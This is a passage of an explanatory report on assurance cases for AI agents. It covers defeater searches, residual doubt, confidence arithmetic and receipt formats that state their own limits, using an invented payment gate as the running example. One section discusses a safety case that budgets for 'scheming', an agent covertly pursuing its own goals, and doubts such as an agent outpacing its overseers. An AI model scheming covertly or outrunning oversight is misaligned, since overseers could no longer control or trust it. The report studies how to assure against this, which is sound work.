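Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, turn to record-keeping. They reviewed 46 papers, again with two people labelling the material independently, and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. From these they designed a one-page form built around six questions. For the agent's credit card, a short version could read:

- **What** does it challenge? The claim that every payment has an approval.
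- **Why** does it matter? The receipts cover only payments through the gate.
- **Who** raised it? An outside auditor with experience of payment fraud.
- **When** does it arise? Whenever the agent has access to a card.
- **Where** does it apply? To online purchases, which do not involve the gate.
- **How** will the company deal with it? It will cancel the card and check every month for new ones.

The form also includes a question about what risk remains afterwards. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. Answering six questions should make such entries harder to write.

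They filled in cards for a drone and a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more from seven systems. The drone's safety case included the assumption that combining several sensors makes detection of other aircraft more reliable. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make the same errors at the same time, so combining them makes detection less reliable. The card also lists a limit of the proposed fix, which is not available on every type of drone.

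A completed card can still have gaps. The drone's card describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit but doesn't give the total time. A reviewer can at least question that claim because somebody wrote it down.

The two case studies show that people who know the form can use it in different fields, but not that it helps anyone find more defeaters or make better decisions. Gohar and colleagues again leave user studies to later work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company lists minor doubts and leaves out serious ones to make its case look strong. They suggest third-party assessments as one remedy.

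### Can language models do the searching?

Searching for defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have asked language models to help. *CoDefeater* (2024), from the group that later produced the checklist and the cards, tested models on two case studies. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined one OpenAI model. According to *LLMs as Judges*, most work of this kind has used eliminative argumentation.

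Gohar and colleagues reviewed such work in a 2025 paper. They called the models promising, but noted that they focused on particular types of defeater, sometimes made things up and still needed human oversight. These findings came from models that are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but new tests are needed to find out.

Research in 2026 has turned to the quality of the defeaters that language models suggest. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about assessing them with natural language processing, which is software that analyses text. Quality matters because a model can produce a long list of defeaters in minutes, and engineers then have to investigate each one or justify ignoring it.

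To judge a model's search for defeaters, a buyer would need to know its precision and recall, as with a monitor. Engineers can measure precision by checking what share of the suggestions are worth investigating. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the real defeaters. Researchers can compare the model's list with one that experts wrote, but the experts may have missed the same things. Researchers could also plant flaws in an assurance case and count how many the model detects, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

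If a vendor uses one model both to write its assurance case and to look for defeaters, the model could miss the same problems both times. People or a different model might notice other problems, but this would need to be tested.

### What a record of the search can show

No search by any of these methods is ever complete, and Goodenough and colleagues accept this limitation. They write an argument's general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence and C the claim. The dots stand for exceptions that nobody has listed, because people use systems in new ways and the systems' surroundings change. They say the best anyone can do is to find as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable.

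Bloomfield and colleagues seem to demand more, because they want confidence that no overlooked doubt could change the verdict on the claim. But they acknowledge that people have to judge whether a case meets this standard, and that the judgment may rest on hazard searches that nobody can declare perfect. A reader who relies on that judgment needs to see what the searchers did.

A good record shows which doubts people raised, who raised them, what evidence they used to answer them and why they stopped looking for more. A buyer worried about stolen passwords can look for that doubt and check the answer. If the doubt isn't there, the buyer can ask about it.

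The record does not show that the remaining doubts are few or unlikely. If only the vendor writes it, it has the same weakness as an agent's own log, because readers cannot tell from it whether the vendor left out a serious doubt. A long list does not prove a thorough search either, since a vendor can split one doubt into ten.

A second, independent search provides some evidence about what the first one missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case in which two reviewers each looked for defeaters in a separate branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. If two people instead searched the whole case separately, a company could estimate the total number of defeaters with the capture-recapture method used for missing log entries. If one person finds eight defeaters, the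 other finds six, and four are on both lists, they have found ten between them, and the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or twelve. But two engineers with the same training will probably overlook the same defeaters, so the true number could be much higher.

The record also goes out of date. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends having a way to quickly investigate new defeaters after release, starting with the most significant. For example, the payment gate's vendor would need to review its list again if the company let a second agent approve invoices on the clerk's behalf.

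## When may a doubt be left standing, and how should confidence be stated?

After the search for defeaters, the payment gate's vendor still had one doubt to pass on for risk assessment: the gate may have a flaw that the forty attacks did not reveal. Someone has to accept that doubt or reject the product, and the buyer needs to know how confident the vendor is.

### A standard for stopping

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) propose that a team may stop investigating doubts when its justification is *indefeasible*, meaning that the team is confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to use the system.

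Confidence does not require certainty. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty about the world, such as whether a piece of evidence is conclusive. More work can reduce both but cannot eliminate them.

A doubt may remain only if the team has consciously accepted it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can withstand two faults. Experience suggests that two is enough, but a third could occur. The engineers have to consider how likely a third fault is and what it would do, then record their decision to accept the risk. If nobody has considered a third fault, the doubt cannot remain, however small it is.

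When assessors judge whether the argument is sound, they ignore the accepted doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this creates an obligation to show, for each doubt, that wrongly accepting it poses little risk even in the worst case. A vendor that skips this step can make an argument look sound just by labelling its weak points "accepted".

### Where the remaining doubts lie

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by the part of the argument they affect. The examples from the payment gate are invented.

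| Kind | What may be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness doubt | The argument leaves out a case. | It covers three ways of submitting a payment, and there may be a fourth. |
| Evidential doubt | A type of evidence has a small, systematic weakness. | Reviewers check a program's warnings by hand and occasionally dismiss a real fault. |
| Interior doubt | A step is logical but may not apply here. | The step assumes that every bank handles a cancelled payment in the same way. |

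If the argument leaves out no case, the evidence supports its premises and every step applies, then the claim is true. The claim can be false only if at least one of these conditions fails, so:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

The limit holds only if the team has identified all the residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that some interior doubts can't be left standing. A team may accept that its explanation of a step is a little unconvincing, but it has to investigate if it suspects that the step is wrong.

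*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests adding *contextual doubt*, which comes from outside factors that affect safety but that the developer cannot control. For the gate, this could be the bank introducing a new kind of payment next year. The proposal is preliminary, and it overlaps with the existing kinds of doubt, since a new kind of payment is also a case that the argument leaves out. Its advantage is prompting the team to consider how the surroundings might change.

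The same paper shows why such doubts are hard to assess. It considers a developer that cannot predict what new cyberattacks its AI system might make possible, and so promises to watch for them after release. The monitoring might miss an attack, and to accept that residual doubt, the developer has to estimate the harm from an attack nobody has imagined yet. The paper tentatively suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the case depends less on predicting the attack.

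### How many small doubts are too many?

Bloomfield and Rushby measure the risk of a doubt by multiplying its likelihood by its consequences, and compare the result with a threshold for concern. They use four labels:

| Label | Meaning | What the team may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold. | Remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. | Count them and assess their combined effect |
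| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total. | Accept the group |
| Negligible | Even many together stay below the threshold. | Accept them |

They write that ten minor doubts of a certain kind might be acceptable "but not 100". Suppose a program checks the gate's code and raises warnings for people to review, and each warning they dismiss has a 0.1% chance of hiding a flaw that lets an unapproved payment through. The chance of at least one such flaw is at most 1% with ten dismissed warnings, but could be nearly 10% with a hundred. A reviewer who looked at each warning separately would not notice this increase in the total risk.

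Teams often cannot calculate the risk this neatly, and nobody may know what a hidden flaw would do. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest at least collecting statistics on how often human reviewers make mistakes. For now, they leave the threshold to expert judgment. It matters whose experts set it, because the vendor may consider a $4,800 loss minor when the buyer is the one losing the money. The buyer should therefore see the threshold and be able to reject it.

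### Assurance deficits

Before Assurance 2.0, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, introduced a related idea, the *assurance deficit*, which it defines as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. Its example is the claim that a program always returns a value, when nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The missing analysis is a deficit whether it would have supported the claim by finding no loops or refuted it by finding one.

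An assurance deficit exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. A vendor that has never asked whether its key could be stolen has an assurance deficit but no residual doubt.

Hawkins and colleagues propose putting the reasons for confidence in a separate argument, linked to each inference, assumption and piece of evidence in the main argument. For each of these, the second argument must give grounds for believing it, show that the team has looked for deficits, and explain why any that remain are acceptable. Separating the two makes weak points easier to find, since they can get lost in a long argument that mixes facts about the system with facts about the testing. But a vendor can still fill in both arguments as a formality. Hawkins later argued in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that a better process for making safety cases would improve them more than new notations would.

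### Why eight out of ten is not 80%

If a vendor has listed ten defeaters and ruled out eight, that count is compatible with almost any probability, so it doesn't justify reporting 80% confidence. If the two remaining defeaters are independent, the chance that both are false is 25% when each has a 50% chance of being true, and 99.8% when each has a 0.1% chance.

The count also depends on how the vendor divides up its doubts. The vendor could split one refuted doubt into eleven narrower ones and raise its score from 8 out of 10 (80%) to 18 out of 20 (90%) without learning anything. Doubts that nobody has listed do not affect the score.

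Bloomfield and Rushby show what a count of doubts would need to work as a probability. In one of their examples, engineers divide the risks into three separate groups, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the total, and have 90%, 95% and 80% confidence that they have dealt with each. The weighted average is 90.5%. A simple count gives every doubt the same weight and assumes that the doubts do not overlap and together cover every way the claim could fail. A list of doubts from a brainstorming session will rarely meet these conditions.

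A count can still show how much of the listed work is left, but it is more useful if the vendor names the two remaining doubts.

### Adding up doubts

For a probability, the vendor has to estimate how likely each premise is to be false. Suppose its claim needs three premises, with these invented estimates:

- The gate blocks every payment that has no approval on record (doubt 0.02).
- The finance system records approvals correctly (doubt 0.03).
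- Approvals from a clerk's account come from that clerk (doubt 0.05).

The chance that at least one premise is false cannot be more than the sum of the three doubts:

0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10

The vendor can therefore have at least 0.90 confidence in all three together, whether or not they tend to fail together. If no two can fail together, the figure is exactly 0.90. If they fail independently, it is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.903. If the smaller doubts come true only when the largest does, it is 0.95. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mistakenly says the lower bound assumes independence, but Bloomfield and Rushby list it as needing no assumption about dependence.

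The 0.90 applies to the premises, so it carries over to the claim only if the three premises are enough to establish the claim. If the vendor has a further doubt of 0.05 about whether they are enough, the guaranteed confidence in the claim falls to 0.85.

Small doubts about each part of a long argument can quickly add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines part of an argument that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. This part alone has seven components that need estimates, and the full safety case is much longer. To be 95% confident in this part overall, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, which, according to the paper, would probably be extremely difficult.

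This method also penalises thorough work, because every premise a team spells out adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend it for general use and now choose a formula according to how the premises support the claim. For example, they multiply the doubts when two different kinds of evidence independently support the same claim. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from an automatic analysis of the code, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%.

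They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is about 89.5%. This is odd because testing alone gave 95%, and finding that the analysis overlaps with the tests should not lower that figure. Their own formula for overlapping evidence would give at least 95%. A buyer who saw only the final figure could not know how much the choice of formula had changed it.

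### Can anyone trust the numbers?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence. Proponents usually supported a technique with a single example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples that produced implausible answers, often by making small changes to the original, and found them for nine of the twelve techniques.

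Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these counterexamples. In one kind, an argument has many strong premises and one that is very weak. If a claim needs all twenty of its premises, and nineteen have 99% confidence but the other has 1%, the claim is almost certainly unsupported, even though the average confidence is about 94%. In another, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.

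Graydon and Holloway conclude that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also repeat a warning that the appearance of rigour could lead people to trust "superficially plausible nonsense".

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 uses numbers only after assessors have judged the argument sound. An assessor would not accept a premise with 1% confidence as true, so nobody would go on to calculate the average. Bloomfield and Rushby see numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments or deciding where more testing would help most.

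This answers the examples that contain an obviously false premise. It helps less with a premise rated at 60%, which one assessor might accept and another reject. It also doesn't meet the demand for validation. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method gives sensible results in examples, but Graydon and Holloway's complaint was that examples are not enough. Someone would have to compare the calculated confidence in many finished systems with how often their claims turned out to be true. Until then, the vendor's 0.90 is a correct calculation from three guesses, and the vendor should publish those guesses with it.

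### Putting confidence into words

Stating confidence in words has also caused serious failures. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. But before the Challenger disaster, engineers had expressed serious concerns in words, and managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger. Vague phrases and precise figures can both hide the reasoning behind them.

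Bloomfield and Rushby want an evaluation to end with a *sentencing statement*, in which the assessor gives a verdict and explains it. The suggested headings include how well the assessor understands the system, whether the evidence is sufficient, which doubts the assessor explored and what evidence could disprove the claim. For the payment gate, an assessor might write:

"I judge the gate adequate for payments of up to $5,000. The evidence that it checks for an approval is strong. I am less sure that approvals always come from the clerk, because I saw the rules for security tokens but not the records of their use. One payment approved while the clerk's token was locked away would change my mind."

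A buyer can disagree with any of these sentences or ask for the missing records. The phrase "high confidence" would give the buyer much less to question.

*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules for the verdict. An assessor may call a basic claim true or false only if the evidence clearly points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain", unless the assessor can justify treating it as an assumption.

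One example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs. Tests provide strong evidence that it does as well as experts looking at the same photographs. But experts may find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, so the claim that the program matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. An average could have hidden this gap behind the good test results.

Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. They would reject any argument that still contained an uncertainty, and they give slight and serious doubts the same label. A vendor that used the method would still need something like Bloomfield and Rushby's risk levels to decide which doubts to accept.

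### Exclusions that empty a claim

All these measures describe confidence in the claim as the vendor has worded it, so the vendor can raise its confidence by claiming less. This is often honest, but the vendor could also exclude every serious source of doubt, such as stolen keys, undiscovered flaws and misused passwords. It could then be almost certain of the remaining claim, which is only that the gate works when none of these problems occurs.

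A buyer can test for this by asking whether the remaining claim still supports the decision the buyer has to make. The buyer reads the claim together with its exclusions, imagines that each excluded event has happened, and asks whether the decision would then be a mistake. If it would, and no other evidence covers the event, the exclusion has removed something the buyer needs.

Suppose the vendor claims that every "allow" receipt shows that someone in the finance team approved the payment, and then excludes theft of the signing key. The result depends on who is relying on the claim:

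| Relying party | Decision | Does the rest of the claim support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whether a clerk approved a disputed payment of $4,800 | No. A thief could have forged the receipt, and the auditor has to rule that out. |
| Bank that pays whenever it sees a valid receipt | Whether to release money | No. A thief with the key could order payments. |
| Manager reviewing the gate's daily receipts | Whether the agent's ordinary mistakes are becoming more common | Mostly. These mistakes do not depend on a stolen key, though forged receipts could distort the count. |

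The vendor should bring key theft back into the argument it gives the auditor and the bank. Under a useful criterion from Hafver and colleagues, an assessor may treat something as an assumption only if there is a reliable way to enforce it, or to detect its failure and respond, or if it is reasonable to demand that somebody else control it. The vendor could meet this criterion by keeping the key in a device that records each use and having someone compare those records with the receipts. If it has no such control, key theft is a doubt about the receipts, and the vendor has to assess its risk.

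Excluding false invoices, by contrast, is reasonable. Paying one would also be a mistake, but the buyer can phone the supplier to check, and the gate's receipts could not have shown whether an invoice was false. An exclusion is reasonable if the relying party has another way to deal with the problem and knows it needs to use it.

### A case with its doubts left open

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months.

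The paper allots half of this probability to harm involving human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to *scheming*, in which the agent covertly pursues its own goals. Its argument covers only scheming and leaves the rest to separate safety cases. But malice and mistakes remain part of the top claim, so readers can see that three-quarters of the allowance depends on arguments made elsewhere. If RobotCorp had excluded them, the claim would have looked much closer to complete.

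Barrett and colleagues also changed the decision RobotCorp has to make, from whether to start using the agent to whether to pay for more work on the case and its controls. The unfinished case could not support using the agent, but it can help with this smaller decision by showing what the extra work would have to achieve. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody compared the cost of that work with its expected benefits.

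The paper publishes a table of 18 defeaters, each with a status and a severity. Five of them, reworded, are:

| Doubt | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI agents may differ too much for the same oversight to work on both. | Superseded by a new argument | Low |
| The agent may act faster than its overseers can respond. | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| Safeguards that the case treats as sufficient together may all fail for the same reason. | Open, acknowledged | High |
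| Nobody has explained where the 1 in 10,000 target came from or assessed confidence in it. | Open | Moderate |
| Employees may change their behaviour unpredictably as they go on using the agent. | Open | High; more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it |

Only the first of the 18 has been dealt with. Six of the other 17 have a high rating in the table, though three of those six concern only a branch that the team plans to delete from the argument. That branch comes from a Google DeepMind safety case that outside reviewers had criticised.

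Barrett and colleagues warn readers not to take an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail, because it may only show where the case needs more work. An open defeater is also not a residual doubt, since nobody has decided to accept it. They say the case is still too immature to assess residual doubt, and by the standard of indefeasibility its top claim is unsupported for now.

The severity ratings also need more explanation. The lack of a basis for the 1 in 10,000 target is rated "moderate", which seems low because every smaller allowance in the case comes from dividing that number. The table has no column for likelihood, so a reader cannot tell whether "high" means a probable problem or an unlikely but severe one. Before RobotCorp could accept any of the 17 doubts, it would have to estimate the likelihood and the harm, and name the person who accepts the risk.

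## How should a non-claim be written so that people and programs can use it?

Suppose the payment gate's vendor has settled on a claim and decided which doubts to accept. It now has to write down the limits for people, such as clerks and auditors, and for programs that check thousands of receipts without supervision. Four designs for records that include their own limits appeared between August and November 2026. Each has a different sole author, and none has been tested much in real use.

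### Six parts of one claim

Brömme writes each claim about a record in six parts. The example is an invented approval, ae-0042, in which a human analyst approves a step that an AI agent proposed.

| Part | Content for ae-0042, reworded |
|---|---|
| Event | The approval itself |
| Property | Evidence that somebody recorded an approval |
| Mechanism | A signed record, a reference to the previous record, and a hash lodged with an outside service |
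| Assumptions | The approver's key is valid, the logging works, and the approver's role and version 1.3 of the policy are on file |
| Limitation | The record does not by itself establish that the approver had the authority, or that the approval was wise or legally sufficient |
| Threat scope | Somebody later denies or alters the approval |

Separate lines for assumptions and limitations keep the two apart: a stolen key would undermine the claim, but an unwise approval would not.

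The threat scope is the least familiar part. A buyer can use it to check whether the claim covers the threat they are worried about. Here, the claim covers an employee denying that they approved a payment, but not forged invoices.

Brömme lists the claim, assumption and limitation for each of fourteen mechanisms, and some of the limitations are easy to overlook. For example, a record that a company has put a fix in place does not establish that the fix works. A reference from one record to the one before it does not establish that the earlier event caused the later one.

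None of the six parts identifies who is responsible for each assumption, so a reader cannot tell who is supposed to protect the approver's key. The parts are also hard for a program to use. Brömme acknowledges that the notation has no rules yet for combining claims or marking one as partly supported, and the paper does not evaluate any working system.

### Limits inside the signed record

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a record format in which every record contains two lists, "covers" and "does_not_cover". The producer signs the whole record, including the lists, so nobody can later delete a limit without breaking the signature. The lists are still only the producer's assertions, as Abak points out, and a vendor can sign a list that leaves out a serious limit.

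The format has four types of record, one for each stage of an action. For a payment of $4,800, they would be:

- **Decision:** the gate decided to release the payment.
- **Control:** the gate sent the instruction, or the bank received it.
- **Execution:** the bank's software reported making the payment, failing to make it or suppressing it.
- **Effect:** somebody observed the result, such as the money in the supplier's account.

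A record of one stage is not evidence that the next stage happened, and a stage with no record has not necessarily failed. The Control and Execution records each contain a hash of the action, so a program can compare what the gate authorised with what the bank reported doing, though matching hashes show only that the two records agree.

Abak also defines three levels of assurance, in a table whose column heading reads "Establishes, and nothing more":

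| Level | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The record has the right structure and its hashes match. | A forger could have made the whole chain. |
| Authenticated | Also, someone signed it with a key that the verifier accepts and has not revoked. | The producer could have signed a false report. |
| Witnessed | Also, an independent witness recently signed the latest entry in the chain, and nobody has cut the chain short of that entry. | The content could be false, events could be missing, or the witness could be dishonest. |

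A witness counts as independent only if its identity and key both differ from the producer's and the verifier's own policy accepts it as independent. A dishonest witness could still sign two versions of the same chain and show them to different people.

The column heading is well drafted because it makes each definition a limit as well as a claim. The level names are less clear on their own. A buyer who sees only "Authenticated" beside a payment could easily think the payment itself has been authenticated, when the level concerns who signed the record.

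Two outsiders have built software for *AIREP*. One wrote a program that produces records for an earlier version, and the other wrote a program that checks records for the current version. The checking program agreed with the expected answer in 17 of 18 test cases. The outsider who wrote it could see the expected answers beforehand, and Abak attributes the one disagreement to a mistake in them. Nobody outside the project has yet produced records and had another outsider check them under the same version.

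### Forbidding the wider claim

A vendor cannot leave out a limit that the format's rules already impose. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) takes this approach. SCITT is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) design for registering signed statements in logs that outsiders can inspect. Toraman's draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

An earlier version of the draft used the phrase "real-world outcome". Reviewers found that it hid three separate claims, each of which can be false while the others are true:

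- A named person authorised exactly this action before it ran.
- The system that received the request reported how it ended.
- The intended physical effect occurred.

Under the new version, producers must not present a receipt as evidence of any of these three. Verifiers must not assert any of them in a result based on a receipt, so a program that had only the gate's receipt could not output "payment completed: true". If a user asks about one of the three, the program must report that the receipt does not establish it. Even a receipt marked "EXECUTED" shows only that the gate dispatched or attempted the action.

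Toraman also separates whether a receipt is valid from whether it is enough for the user's purpose. A bank that asks for proof of delivery could get a valid receipt that is good evidence of something else. A program that reports only "valid" hides this mismatch, and one that reports "invalid" wrongly suggests that the receipt is faulty.

These rules apply to every vendor that adopts the format, but somebody who has only the receipt can't see them. Programs can also break them. Toraman made five faulty receipts that the draft requires verifiers to reject, including one that marked an action as both a simulation and real, and one dated in the thirteenth month. The project's five verifiers, each written in a different programming language, all accepted every receipt.

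The five verifiers had agreed on the project's shared tests, but four of them derived, directly or indirectly, from the fifth, and programs with a common origin can easily share a mistake. Toraman publishes a long list of these failures beside the rules, so a buyer can compare what the draft requires with what the software does.

### What a pass or a fail hides

Toraman requires verifiers to distinguish between four results when evidence is missing or inconclusive. The table applies them to invented situations in which the question is whether a $4,800 payment reached the supplier.

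| Result | Meaning | Situation | What the buyer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not claimed | The producer made no claim about this. | The vendor offers a receipt only as proof that the gate released the payment. | Ask the bank |
| Not provided | A claim may exist, but the verifier has no acceptable evidence for it. | The vendor says that the bank confirmed the transfer, but has not supplied the confirmation. | Ask the vendor for it |
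| Not applicable | The question does not arise. | The gate blocked the payment. | Nothing |
| Indeterminate | There is evidence, but it does not settle the question. | The bank confirms one transfer of $4,800 on a day when the gate released two. | Ask for the payment reference |

Suppose a program can report only "pass" or "fail". If it reports "fail" in all four situations, the clerk may pay again when the supplier already has the money. If it reports "pass" because it found no error, the company may ignore a supplier who is still waiting. Either way, the buyer doesn't learn whom to ask.

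Abak uses a different set of outcomes to report whether a record has earned a level of assurance. A *failure* means the verifier tested a condition and it did not hold, for example because the signature was wrong. *Withheld* means the verifier could not test a condition because it lacked something it needed, such as the list of revoked keys. A *caveat* is a warning that does not lower the level, for example that the record names a different signature method from the one the verifier has on file.

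A withheld condition never counts as a pass. If the list of revoked keys is missing, the record stays at the Core level and the result lists the missing check. A verifier that could only pass or fail the record would have to either reject it as a forgery or accept it despite the chance that the key was stolen.

Toraman's tests show how this goes wrong in working software. Toraman gave the five verifiers an honest chain of two receipts and a list containing the correct key, and all five accepted the chain. Toraman then supplied the same key in a newer file format that can also record when a key was retired. Only one verifier could read this format, and the other four failed to find the key and reported that somebody had tampered with the receipts.

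In another test, Toraman supplied an honest, complete chain with a checkpoint (a signed note of a chain's latest entry) that an attacker had signed. Without a list of trusted keys, all five verifiers again reported tampering with the chain. Anyone who could add such a checkpoint to the vendor's evidence could therefore make honest records look forged.

The draft has a rule against this, which is that a failure to authenticate or understand one object must not produce a finding about another. An accurate report would have been that the verifier could not read the key file and had not checked the receipts.

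### Should every record have a default non-claim?

*AIREP* and the SCITT draft differ on whether the record should contain its limits. Someone on the SCITT mailing list proposed adding a "physical_completion" field to every receipt, with "none" as its default value. Toraman refused for two reasons.

One practical reason was that a new field would change each receipt's contents, and so its hash, signature and link to the next receipt, so the project would need a new version of the format to add it.

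The other is that, as Toraman writes, "a default is not a statement". A default of "none" could mean that the vendor considered whether the physical effect occurred and claims nothing about it, or that the vendor has never heard of the question.

The second reason is stronger, because a new version would solve the practical problem but not the ambiguity. A non-claim is more useful to a buyer if someone has thought about it. A vendor that has considered whether its receipts can prove delivery can probably explain where to find better evidence.

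*AIREP*'s "does_not_cover" list avoids the objection in principle, because the producer writes its contents. But a developer can write the list once and let the software copy it into a million records, which effectively makes it a default. Brandes found this problem in the examples for Brandes's own record format. The examples covered five subjects, but all eight passages on how to challenge a decision were identical, so a dispute about a data label had to follow the same route as one about a piece of software.

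The two approaches suit different limits. No receipt from a payment gate can show that an invoice is genuine, so the format's rules can state this limit, and no vendor can then omit it. The agent may also have a company credit card, depending on the customer, so somebody has to check. That limit belongs in a dated statement that names whoever checked. The vendor could keep the statement separate from the receipts and link the two by hash, which is how Toraman proposes to attach later evidence about an outcome.

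### What a program can check

Brandes's *Record Sufficiency* tests how much a program can tell about whether a decision record answers a reader's questions. A decision record explains how an open question became an official status, such as an accepted label or an image released for publication.

Brandes calls such a record *sufficient* if it is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by asking what a reader could no longer do if one answer were missing. The seventh question is what the status does not establish. In one invented record, a company may use a photograph on its own web page in three countries for six months. The answer to the seventh question is that this permission does not cover paid social media, and that a signed record of the photograph's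 origin does not give anyone the right to publish it.

Brandes then distinguishes four properties that people often run together:

| Property | Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does the record have the required fields, and do they agree with each other? | A program |
| Adequacy | Are the answers specific enough to use? | A reader |
| Fidelity | Is the record true? | Evidence from outside the record |
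| Merits | Was the decision right? | A review of the decision |

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful. A record of a wrong decision can still be sufficient, and it is especially useful because it helps a reader find the mistake.

To see what conformance involves, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and introduced one defect into each copy. A program then checked the copies against the format's *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields and what they may contain.

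| Defect | Copies | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required section or identifying field is missing. | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions is blank. | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for this subject is missing. | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other. | 30 | 0 |

The total of 51 out of 164 is not a detection rate for real records, because Brandes chose how many copies had each defect. Brandes wrote three more checks, which caught the other 113 copies. This is unsurprising because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects.

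In a more informative test, Brandes emptied a record as far as the schema allowed. The schema accepted it with all 19 fields that answer the ten questions blank, so the record had no claim, no rule, no limits and no way to challenge the decision. A vendor that advertises "schema-valid records" has therefore not shown that its records contain any non-claims. A check for blank fields would catch this case, and every vendor should run one.

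No check of this kind can catch a well-written lie. Brandes rewrote a record of a split decision so that everyone appeared to agree, and the false record passed all four checks. As with an agent's log, only a record by another writer would expose the lie. In a different record, someone described a rule truthfully but applied it wrongly. That record also passed, but a reader could find the error by applying the rule to the listed evidence.

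Brandes also looked at real records. European Union law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and a public database holds these statements. Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade the statements, and checked the grades. Five statements used a yes-or-no field to indicate that the content was not considered illegal. None explained in its own words what the restriction did not establish.

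One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another admitted that it had copied a date from elsewhere so that it could upload the statement. Brandes concludes that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer". The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day, but these two cases show that a completed field can be useless. Brandes did not test whether people make better use of a sufficient record, and whether readers heed stated limits at all is a separate question.

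### Two older practices

Software security has more experience with publishing the limits of its claims. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way to users. Producers use a short label such as "Build Level 3" to show customers which set of practices they followed. The specification also has a section headed "What SLSA doesn't cover", which lists code quality, the trustworthiness of the producer, and the security of dependencies (the other software a program relies on).

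SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that if a program could reach a level only after all its dependencies had, every producer would have to wait for the producers of those dependencies. A level therefore covers a single build and leaves out dependencies, so producers can work at the same time and start where the risk is greatest.

An AI vendor could copy two things from this specification. It includes the limits as well as the levels, and it gives a reason for this limit, so readers can tell that somebody chose it deliberately. A customer who sees only a "Build Level 3" badge sees neither the limits nor the reason, so a vendor should link to the limits beside the label.

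The *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, shows how to handle assumptions. The developer writes a *security target*. According to *Developer intro to CC* (2024), by the evaluation company atsec, this document records the developer and evaluator's agreement on the product's exact security properties and the exact scope of the evaluation. It also describes the product settings and surroundings for which the result is valid, so a customer who changes the settings may be using a product that has not been evaluated.

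The security target lists assumptions alongside the threats and the organisation's security policies. A typical assumption, described in an official Common Criteria document, is that administrators always follow the policies in the security target. This is demanding, because real administrators share passwords and skip steps. A customer who knows about the assumption can train administrators and check their work. The standard also has a section on security objectives for the operational environment, which state what the product's surroundings must achieve. The payment gate's vendor already goes further by naming who is responsible for each assumption.

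### The payment gate's finished statement

The table below puts these ideas together for the payment gate. All the details are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 2.3 of the gate releases no payment unless someone in the finance team has approved its payee, account number and amount. |
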